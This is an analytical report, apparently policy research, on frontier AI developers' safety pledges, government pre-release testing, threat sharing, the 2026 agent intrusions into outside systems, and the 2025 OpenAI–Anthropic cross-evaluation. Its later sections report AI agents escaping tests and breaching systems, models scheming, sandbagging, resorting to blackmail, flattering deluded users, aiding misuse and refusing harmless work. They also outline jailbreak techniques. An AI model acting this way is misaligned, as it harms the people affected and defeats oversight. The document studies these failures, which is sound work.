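Before Trump took office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that she expected companies to face less federal pressure and safety to become a lower priority. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledges covered. Many critics of the AI industry have blamed competition, rather than the policy change, for weakened promises. If the policy change was the main cause, companies should have kept their promises fairly well until January 2025 and then weakened them. If competition was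 the main cause, the promises that took time or money to keep should have weakened most, including before the policy change and outside the United States.

The dates partly support the second explanation. The White House signatories' low compliance scores are based on documents from before the revocation, so the revocation cannot have caused them. OpenAI's reported one-week test of GPT-4o also took place while Biden's order was in force. Mistral AI, a French company, missed the Seoul deadline in February 2025, and a change in American policy can hardly explain why it had not written a framework in the previous eight months.

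American companies did not abandon their promises as soon as Trump took office. Meta published its safety framework two weeks after he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats. The companies may have prepared the framework and the agreement under Biden, but they could still have cancelled them.

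Companies themselves also point to competition, at least for promises that would slow them down. Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, 13 months after the revocation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, questioned whether it made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

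Kaplan's explanation is convenient for Anthropic, since it puts the responsibility on rivals. Engadget suggested that the company's rising valuation might have influenced the change, and also linked it to pressure from the Pentagon. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons. That does not obviously explain why the company would weaken a promise about stopping developing dangerous models.

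The policy reversal explains some changes better than competition over speed does. People of Color in Tech reports that several technology companies removed language about diversity, equity and inclusion from their websites after the election. The administration's hostility to such programmes gave them a reason to do this that competition did not.

Government policy also affects how much competitive pressure a company faces. If the law requires every American developer to run the same test, none falls behind the others by running it, which eases the collective action problem that Askell and her co-authors described. The revocation of Biden's order made such a law much less likely, although the order itself had not imposed a common test. It had required developers to report test results but set no minimum length or standard for the tests. A company that had promised to test carefully while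 it waited for legislation now had to decide whether to continue without knowing if its rivals would ever have to do the same.

The evidence therefore suggests that competition was the main reason companies weakened their promises on testing and stopping development, and that the policy reversal made the problem worse. It also suggests that the reversal was one cause of the reduced attention to bias. Neither conclusion is certain, because both pressures grew during 2025 and companies seldom fully explain why they changed a policy.

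### Government testing in 2026

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The five companies did not include Meta or Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier developer now took part.

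CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, or about two a month if it did them all after August 2024. Some covered unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals would not hide what a model could do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where experts from several agencies can use information about weapons and threats that companies do not have.

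This gives companies a practical reason to take part whoever is president, and it makes the agreements more likely to change what companies do than a promise to run tests they would have run anyway. But NIST's announcement does not include model names or results, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 40 evaluations led a company to delay a release or improve a safeguard.

The center was also vulnerable to political interference. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his links to Anthropic, his former employer. The center had no permanent basis in law. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That account relies on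 unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, a company in a dispute with the White House would have reason to worry about how officials might use its test results.

In 2026 the administration, which had rejected regulation a year earlier, also began to control who could use some models. On 26 June Anthropic said the government would let it release Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, but only to selected American companies and agencies. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic was soon discussing wider access with officials, and Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards, was available worldwide by 1 July.

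On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not publish the document, the measures testers would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Unless the White House or a company releases the text, the public cannot check whether developers follow it.

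#### The block on British access

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested American models before release for several years, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute early access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

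Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the beginning of September. Both can be true if American officials had finished reviewing Astra before the institute tested it. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official claimed.

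The request did not clearly break the Bletchley agreement. Under the 2023 summary, each government was responsible for testing models developed in its own country. Other countries were to receive the results only when the home government thought sharing them was safe, and they were not promised the models themselves before release. However, the American institute had planned in 2024 to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. If British testers receive a model only after an American review, they have less time to find faults before its release.

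On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision to impose the block, and neither Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked with technology executives.

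The public evidence for the reversal therefore comes mainly from the British side, which had lobbied for it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, when asked how long the reversal would last, said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British testing agreements with companies offer limited protection. Microsoft, for example, announced one in May, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, but Washington could make the same request of Microsoft that it made of OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

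## Sharing warnings about threats and misuse

Government testers usually examine a model shortly before or after its release. Developers continue to monitor how people use their models, so they are often the first to learn that someone has found a way around the safeguards. The same method may also work on a competitor's model, and a private warning could alert the competitor before an attack occurs. But the company that sends the warning takes on most of the legal and commercial risk, while the competitor gets most of the benefit.

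The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to make it easier to share warnings about threats and misuse. Outsiders can learn what kinds of information it covers, but very little about how often the companies use it.

### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to settle what members could share and what legal protection they needed, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the members then signed the agreement. Sharing is voluntary, so a company that withholds a finding does not appear to break it.

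| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Faults that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks; data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Details of a hacking group, its methods or the traces it leaves |
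| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy |

One discovery can produce information in all three categories. Suppose a company finds that a criminal group is using a prompt to get past its model's safeguards, and that the model then writes code that could shut down a water plant. The prompt is a vulnerability, the group is a threat, and the model's ability to write the code is a capability of concern. A rival that receives all this information can block the prompt, search its accounts for the group, and test whether its own model could write similar code.

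The agreement mainly covers severe risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks, so a new way to make a model produce racist jokes would probably fall outside it.

Only the Forum's six members can receive the information. This excludes xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer, although a jailbreak that works on a member's model may also work on theirs. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. In May it was still working on this and exploring what it could share with governments.

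Recipients may use what they learn only for the purposes listed under nine headings in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, they may improve their safeguards, design safety tests, look for intruders or create training data that corrects a known safety gap. They may not use the information to improve their products in other ways. If a company learns that a rival's unreleased model is unusually good at biology, it may build a test for dangerous biological skills, but it may not use that information to plan a competing product. This rule is hard to enforce because an engineer who has read about a rival's model cannot forget it when working on something else.

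Competition law also limits what rivals can tell one another, because they could use a safety forum to coordinate prices or launches. A technical description of a jailbreak carries little risk of this, but a company that tells its rivals a failed safety test will delay its next model by three months also gives them valuable commercial information. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements comply with competition law and protect intellectual property. But Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that effective sharing depended on clear guidance about what competition and export control law allows. He also wanted clarity on when information that companies volunteer to government agencies could become public. His remarks suggest lawyers were still uncertain about the limits more than a year after the companies had signed.

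### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", which people often use interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Participants | Developers, researchers and governments | A company notifies an authority | The company's own teams, those affected and outside specialists |
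| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Usual basis | Voluntary | Law or regulation | The company's own plans |

Responding to an incident, reporting it and sharing information about it are separate tasks, and a company can do any one of them well while neglecting the others. For example, if an AI agent breaks out of a test and enters a hospital's computers, the developer responds by stopping the agent, securing its own systems and helping the hospital. It reports what happened to the responsible authority, and it shares how the agent got out with other developers so that they can close the same gap.

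The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels are better suited to near misses and early warning signs, because a law requiring companies to report every anomaly would make the serious cases harder to find. It also warns that companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem creates a legal duty to report it. In slides for a NIST workshop two days later, the Forum wrote that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

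The argument is reasonable for minor faults, but it also suits the companies, because they get to decide who hears about most of their mistakes. If six developers discuss a near miss only among themselves, the owner of the system that an agent nearly entered may never learn it was at risk.

### What the companies exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum gave its first account of the results in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which can have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and to build datasets for testing how models respond to them. For example, a question about how a virus spreads between people could come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack.

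By May the Forum was reporting that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gave no examples, and neither account includes the number of warnings, the companies that sent them or how long recipients took to act, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish totals, such as how many warnings its members exchanged in a year and how many led to a fix.

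The most specific public evidence of warnings between rivals predates the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies. Those researchers could have read the published findings anyway, so the Forum probably helped by getting the news to the right people sooner. This is still useful, because in 2019 OpenAI often did not know whom to contact at other organisations that had copied GPT-2, and a permanent channel solves this problem.

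### Public threat reports

Developers also publish reports on how people misuse their models. In an early example from February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had worked together against five hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They said OpenAI had closed the groups' accounts. The two companies compete, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, so their cooperation is weak evidence that rivals without such a tie would do the same.

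Anthropic's August 2025 report, which Meserole cited in his testimony, described fairly unskilled criminals who used AI to carry out attacks and to develop and sell ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Google's November 2025 report described malware that, while running, prompted a general-purpose model to write malicious functions on demand. Security software that searches for known malicious code may miss code written during an attack.

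The companies also see different parts of an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly see what people ask their models to do. Google and Microsoft see this too, but they also run email services, operating systems and security products, so they can sometimes see what reaches the victim. A report from one company may therefore explain an attack that another saw only in part.

Anyone can read a public report, including hospitals, small developers and companies outside the Forum. Attackers can read it too, so its writers have to leave out details that a confidential warning could include. Each company also chooses which cases to publish. A company that describes ten cases may have more misuse than one that describes three, or it may be better at detecting misuse or more willing to discuss it. The reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse occur, but a poor basis for ranking the companies.

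### Evidence about distillation

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about Chinese competitors that copied their models through distillation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies wanted to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service.

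Sharing warnings could help developers detect misuse spread across many accounts. Suppose a company wants a million answers from a rival's model and divides its questions among 10,000 accounts. Each account asks only 100 questions, so it looks like an ordinary customer. But if one developer discovers that many of these accounts use the same few payment cards or network addresses, it can tell other developers, who can search for them among their own customers.

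Developers also have a stronger commercial reason to share this evidence than to share a jailbreak. If criminals misuse one company's model, the damage to its reputation may even send customers to its competitors. But a successful copy of any leading model could take sales from all the leading developers, so each gains if its rivals stop the copying too.

The dates fit this explanation but don't prove it. Meserole cites public statements about distillation that all three companies made in February 2026, and by April they were sharing evidence, whereas the Forum's founders took 20 months from its launch to sign the general agreement. But the companies already had that agreement when they turned to distillation, so they would have been faster in any case. A better test would compare the number of warnings members send about copying with the number about dangerous misuse, but the Forum publishes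 neither.

A warning about distillation can protect the public as well as sales. If Meserole is right that copies without safeguards are a security threat, such a warning fits the agreement's limits on use. But he also said that guidance on this subject would be "especially valuable", perhaps because cooperating against a competitor raises harder questions under competition law than cooperating against hackers.

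### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers found that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests. The Forum's agreement covers such findings because it lists cyberattack skills and model autonomy among the capabilities of concern. The incidents are therefore a fair test of whether the companies warned one another.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack on its systems, announcing on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an intrusion by AI agents earlier that week (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI was meanwhile investigating its own systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and realised that its own agents were responsible only after learning that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI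 made this public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations (Sibenco).

Much less is known about Google and Meta. A Ukrainian news site reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May (bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*). The site did not say when Google discovered or disclosed this, and its report needs checking against a statement from Google. It is unclear whether Meta had a similar incident to disclose, or when.

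| Company | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (victim) | Week of 13 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Date unclear | 30 July |
| Google | Date unclear; incident reportedly in May | Date unclear; press report by September |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these accounts describes one frontier developer warning another about the incidents. OpenAI, the company responsible, was in contact with Hugging Face, the victim, but by then Hugging Face had already acted. There is therefore no public evidence that the agreement worked in its most serious test so far. This does not show that the agreement failed, because the companies would have kept any warnings confidential.

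If the report about Google is correct and Google noticed the problem in May, a warning then could have prompted other developers to check their test systems almost two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But a company can only warn others about dangers it has recognised. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

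Public disclosure may have partly served the purpose of a private warning. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its past tests and found more unauthorised actions, including one in Australia. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so Anthropic may have been checking its own records for the same reason, though this cannot be confirmed from the dates alone.

#### The delay in telling Australia

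In June an experimental OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got past the access controls of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached files that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates most of what followed, using emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

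| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform Australia's cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
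| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovering the breach and notifying the government to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explains at most part of the delay. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, and it then took at least 29 more to email the government. It sent the email to an address that the public uses to report security flaws, which staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable.

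The Australian authorities were slow too. After staff first saw the email, it took four days to reach the cyber intelligence agency, partly because of a weekend. An official at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's agreement. Governments can have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet, so other developers cannot rely on them to pass on a warning quickly.

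### Australia's plan for mandatory notification

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to notify it rapidly of incidents. A new regulator would enforce this duty with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would also have to manage security and serious risks, allow independent evaluations of their models, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards.

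The duty is still a proposal, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It has not yet decided which companies the law will cover, what counts as an incident, or what "rapidly" means. A government review of the Medicare breach recommended only that ministers consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

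The law's effect will depend on its wording. If it had required companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before that, during which OpenAI may not have noticed anything. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)).

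Kwon also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Anthropic told parliament that it would too, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Their support makes commercial sense, because a company that voluntarily reports its failures looks worse than a competitor that stays silent. A law would remove this disadvantage by requiring both to report.

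Companies may still fear that a regulator will use their reports to punish them. The parliamentary inquiry's final report therefore recommends limited-use protections, which would stop regulators from penalizing companies on the basis of certain information they had to disclose. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties for what they found. The government has agreed to explore such protections but has not promised to adopt them. The protections would partly address the Forum's concern that reporting duties discourage companies from discussing their mistakes.

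Britain has a similar gap. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. It listed the lack of mandatory reporting among ten weaknesses in British policy.

Under the Australian duty, companies would report to the government. The announced plan does not require developers to warn their competitors, nor does it require the regulator to pass reports on to them. If an agent escapes through a flaw that several companies' test systems share, the other companies may still depend on a voluntary warning through the Forum.

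## Rival developers testing each other's models

A company's own tests may miss faults in its models, because the people who design the tests tend to look for problems they already know about. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August.

### How the exercise worked

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes the tests Anthropic ran in June and early July. OpenAI (2025) published its half of the exercise separately.

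| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models tested | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Own models tested for comparison | The four OpenAI models | The two Claude models |
| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage |
| Claude's reasoning | On in most tests | Off in the main automated tests |

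o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The Claude models can do this too, but a tester can switch it off.

All six models were already available to the public, and each company tested its rival's through the ordinary API, although Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, wrote that the companies had "briefly opened up their closely guarded AI models". The only special access was that the companies relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside a model, much as developers often do for government testers. The companies also showed each other their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

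### OpenAI's tests of Claude

Several of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model keeps following a developer's instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. In one, the developer's hidden instructions contained a password, and the user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In a harder version, Opus 4 once identified the trick and refused, but included the password in its explanation.

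For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or asking how people did something "in the past". The past-tense wording worked on Claude more often than on o3. Claude scored slightly lower than OpenAI's reasoning models, but after reading many of the failures, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the software that graded the answers. In one prompt, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away disabled tenants. The software passed Sonnet 4, which bluntly refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants and explained the landlord's legal duties.

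The factual tests measured hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. The models could not search the web but could decline to answer. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. On questions about real people, o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more errors. GPT-4o did best on that test.

A second test used short questions that its designers chose because they were difficult for ChatGPT. Refusals depended heavily on the subject. Both Claude models declined about a third of the history questions, but on music Opus 4 declined 62% and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. When they answered questions on music and entertainment, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. At these rates, out of 100 music questions Opus 4 would get 19 right and 19 wrong, while Sonnet 4 would get about five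 right and 14 wrong. OpenAI's models almost always tried to answer, so they got more questions right and more wrong.

OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers on this test, so which did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If one model answers 90 of 100 questions and another answers 30, and each is right half the time, the first gives 45 correct and 45 false answers and the second gives 15 of each. A user who checks every answer might prefer the first model, but the second would be safer for anyone who acts on the answers without checking.

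The last group of tests looked for scheming, including lying, deliberately underperforming and secretly sabotaging a task. OpenAI had designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and ran each one 100 times. In one scenario, an AI agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a powerful tool, then found that using it would produce a much better result. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning enabled schemed more. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, average scheming rates were below 25% for every model. Some models recognised that they were being tested and might have behaved differently if they had thought the situation was real, so even a low rate is hard to interpret.

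### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic mostly used a version of Claude as an automated auditor. It invented situations and played the user in long conversations with the model under test. A second copy of Claude scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

The clearest problem was cooperation with misuse. When developer instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks, make drugs and bombs, and develop spyware. Some requests succeeded only after several attempts or with a thin excuse such as "research", but most needed neither. Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it resisted more and often complied only when given a more elaborate pretext. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious.

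Some of the misuse was smaller in scale. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 agreed to move a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky investments, even though she worried about market swings. The plan would have raised her annual fees from about 1% to about 3%.

According to Bowman and colleagues, every model tested from the two companies, except o3, struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with and praise for the user. In the worst conversations, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed to be having delusions. It usually expressed doubt and suggested getting help at first, then gave way after a few turns when the user ignored the advice. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often, but even o3 sometimes did, once giving detailed advice to a simulated cancer patient who believed an oncologist was poisoning them.

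Anthropic also found that o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the other models.

### Why the results are not a ranking

The two papers measured different kinds of refusal, so a ranking of models by refusals would depend on which paper it used. The Claude models refused most often in OpenAI's factual tests, where refusing meant admitting uncertainty. In Anthropic's conversations, o3 refused most often, turning down harmless work.

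Each company had also built its tests around its own models. OpenAI's staff had found many of their prompts by attacking OpenAI models, then tried them on Claude. A prompt that exploits a weakness in GPT-4o may miss a different weakness in Claude, which gives Claude an advantage. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind, which could favour OpenAI's models in the same way.

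Other differences put each developer's models at a disadvantage in the other's tests. Anthropic's main tests made models write requests to use software tools as plain text, a format Anthropic had optimised for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's own tool-calling system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations, often announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. OpenAI's grader tended to mark down Claude's more nuanced refusals, as the landlord example shows.

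OpenAI usually tested Claude with reasoning on, whereas Anthropic's main tests had it off. This choice could change how the models ranked. In an OpenAI test in which a model had to tutor a pupil without giving away the answer, Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. OpenAI could also read and quote Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out tests that depended on seeing the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

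The ranking of models can change even within one paper. Bowman and colleagues write in their summary that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but their detailed results group o4-mini with the models that did worse on misuse. In another of their experiments, o3 was no better than the Claude models at resisting misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned against precise comparisons. The results are better evidence that a model can behave in a certain way than of how often it does so, or whether it does so more than a rival.

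Each company reported some results from the exercise that reflected well on the other's models. OpenAI found that Claude was better at keeping to a developer's instructions, and Anthropic found that o3 was often at least as good as its own best public models.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had launched in early August, was less sycophantic, hallucinated less and resisted misuse better, partly because of a new training method called Safe Completions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 after the exercise and found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy compared with Opus 4. It had also changed Claude's standing instructions and expected the change to reduce sycophancy for many users.

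Neither company said that its rival's findings had caused these improvements. Anthropic finished its tests about a month before GPT-5 came out, by which time much of the work on the model was probably done, and OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. The tests may therefore have had little added effect on the models.

The evidence is stronger that the exercise improved the tests. OpenAI's grading errors affected every model but were more common with Claude, so testing a rival's models made them easier to see. Anthropic said the exercise helped it find many ways to improve its own evaluations, though it gave few details.

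### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, after the tests and before the results came out, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while preparing GPT-5. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

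OpenAI said that testing rivals' models was standard practice in the industry and called the decision disappointing. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the models' coding, writing and safety, and that Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

That exception let the two companies keep cooperating on safety while they competed for customers, but it is hard to apply. If OpenAI asks Claude to write 1,000 programs and checks them for security flaws, it learns both how safe Claude's code is and how good it is. The safety findings belong in a safety report, but the quality findings would help OpenAI set targets for its next model. Anthropic can see the requests OpenAI sends, but not how OpenAI's engineers use the answers.

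### Talks on a second round

OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Zeff that such cooperation was becoming more important as AI entered a "consequential" stage. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they took a lot of organising and required expertise in unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its test materials so that anyone could use them.

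In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a more formal arrangement. Their lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to a summary of that report in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

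The promise about data would have eased worries about distillation, but depending on its wording, it could also have made findings harder to check. Both 2025 papers quoted conversations with the rival's models, which outsiders could read and judge for themselves.

News outlets disagreed about whether the talks were continuing. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* described them as ongoing. Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, published on an investment website, reported that the deal had fallen through at the contract stage. All three followed the same original report, whose headline says only that the companies "neared" a deal. By December 2026 there was no public sign of a signed agreement, a second exercise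 or a similar exercise involving other developers.

### Elon Musk's proposal

In July 2026, Musk suggested a much broader scheme, according to Fortune. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and would give competitors a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company was not dealing with a flagged security problem.

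Musk returned to the idea on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to run their safety tests on one another's models before release. He compared the present system to pupils marking their own homework. He conceded his plan might not be perfect but thought it would make finding problems far more likely. He said his rivals had not agreed to it.

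| | 2025 exercise | Agreement discussed in 2026 | Musk's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | Five American companies and three or four Chinese ones |
| Models | Already public | Already on sale | Not yet released |
| Result | Both companies published findings | No signed agreement known | Rivals had not agreed by September 2026 |

The main attraction of Musk's plan is that rivals would test models before release, when developers could fix faults before they affected the public. Government testers already receive some unreleased models, but rivals may know more about how such models fail, and they have a commercial reason to search thoroughly for faults.

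Competition could make rival developers unreliable testers of each other's models. A company about to launch its own model would gain if a false alarm delayed a competitor's, so someone neutral would have to decide which alarms were serious. Early access would also show rivals what a new model can do while they still had time to respond.

A week or two of testing might not be enough either. One of Anthropic's automated audits took about 30 minutes, so running the 50 it used for each model in sequence would take about 25 hours. But both companies found that automatic scores could be wrong and that researchers had to read the conversations. With eight companies in the scheme, each model would go to seven rivals, and a round covering one model from each company would require 56 evaluations.

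Including Chinese developers would be harder still. That same month the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models even from the British government's testers, and American companies were already accusing Chinese competitors of copying their models.

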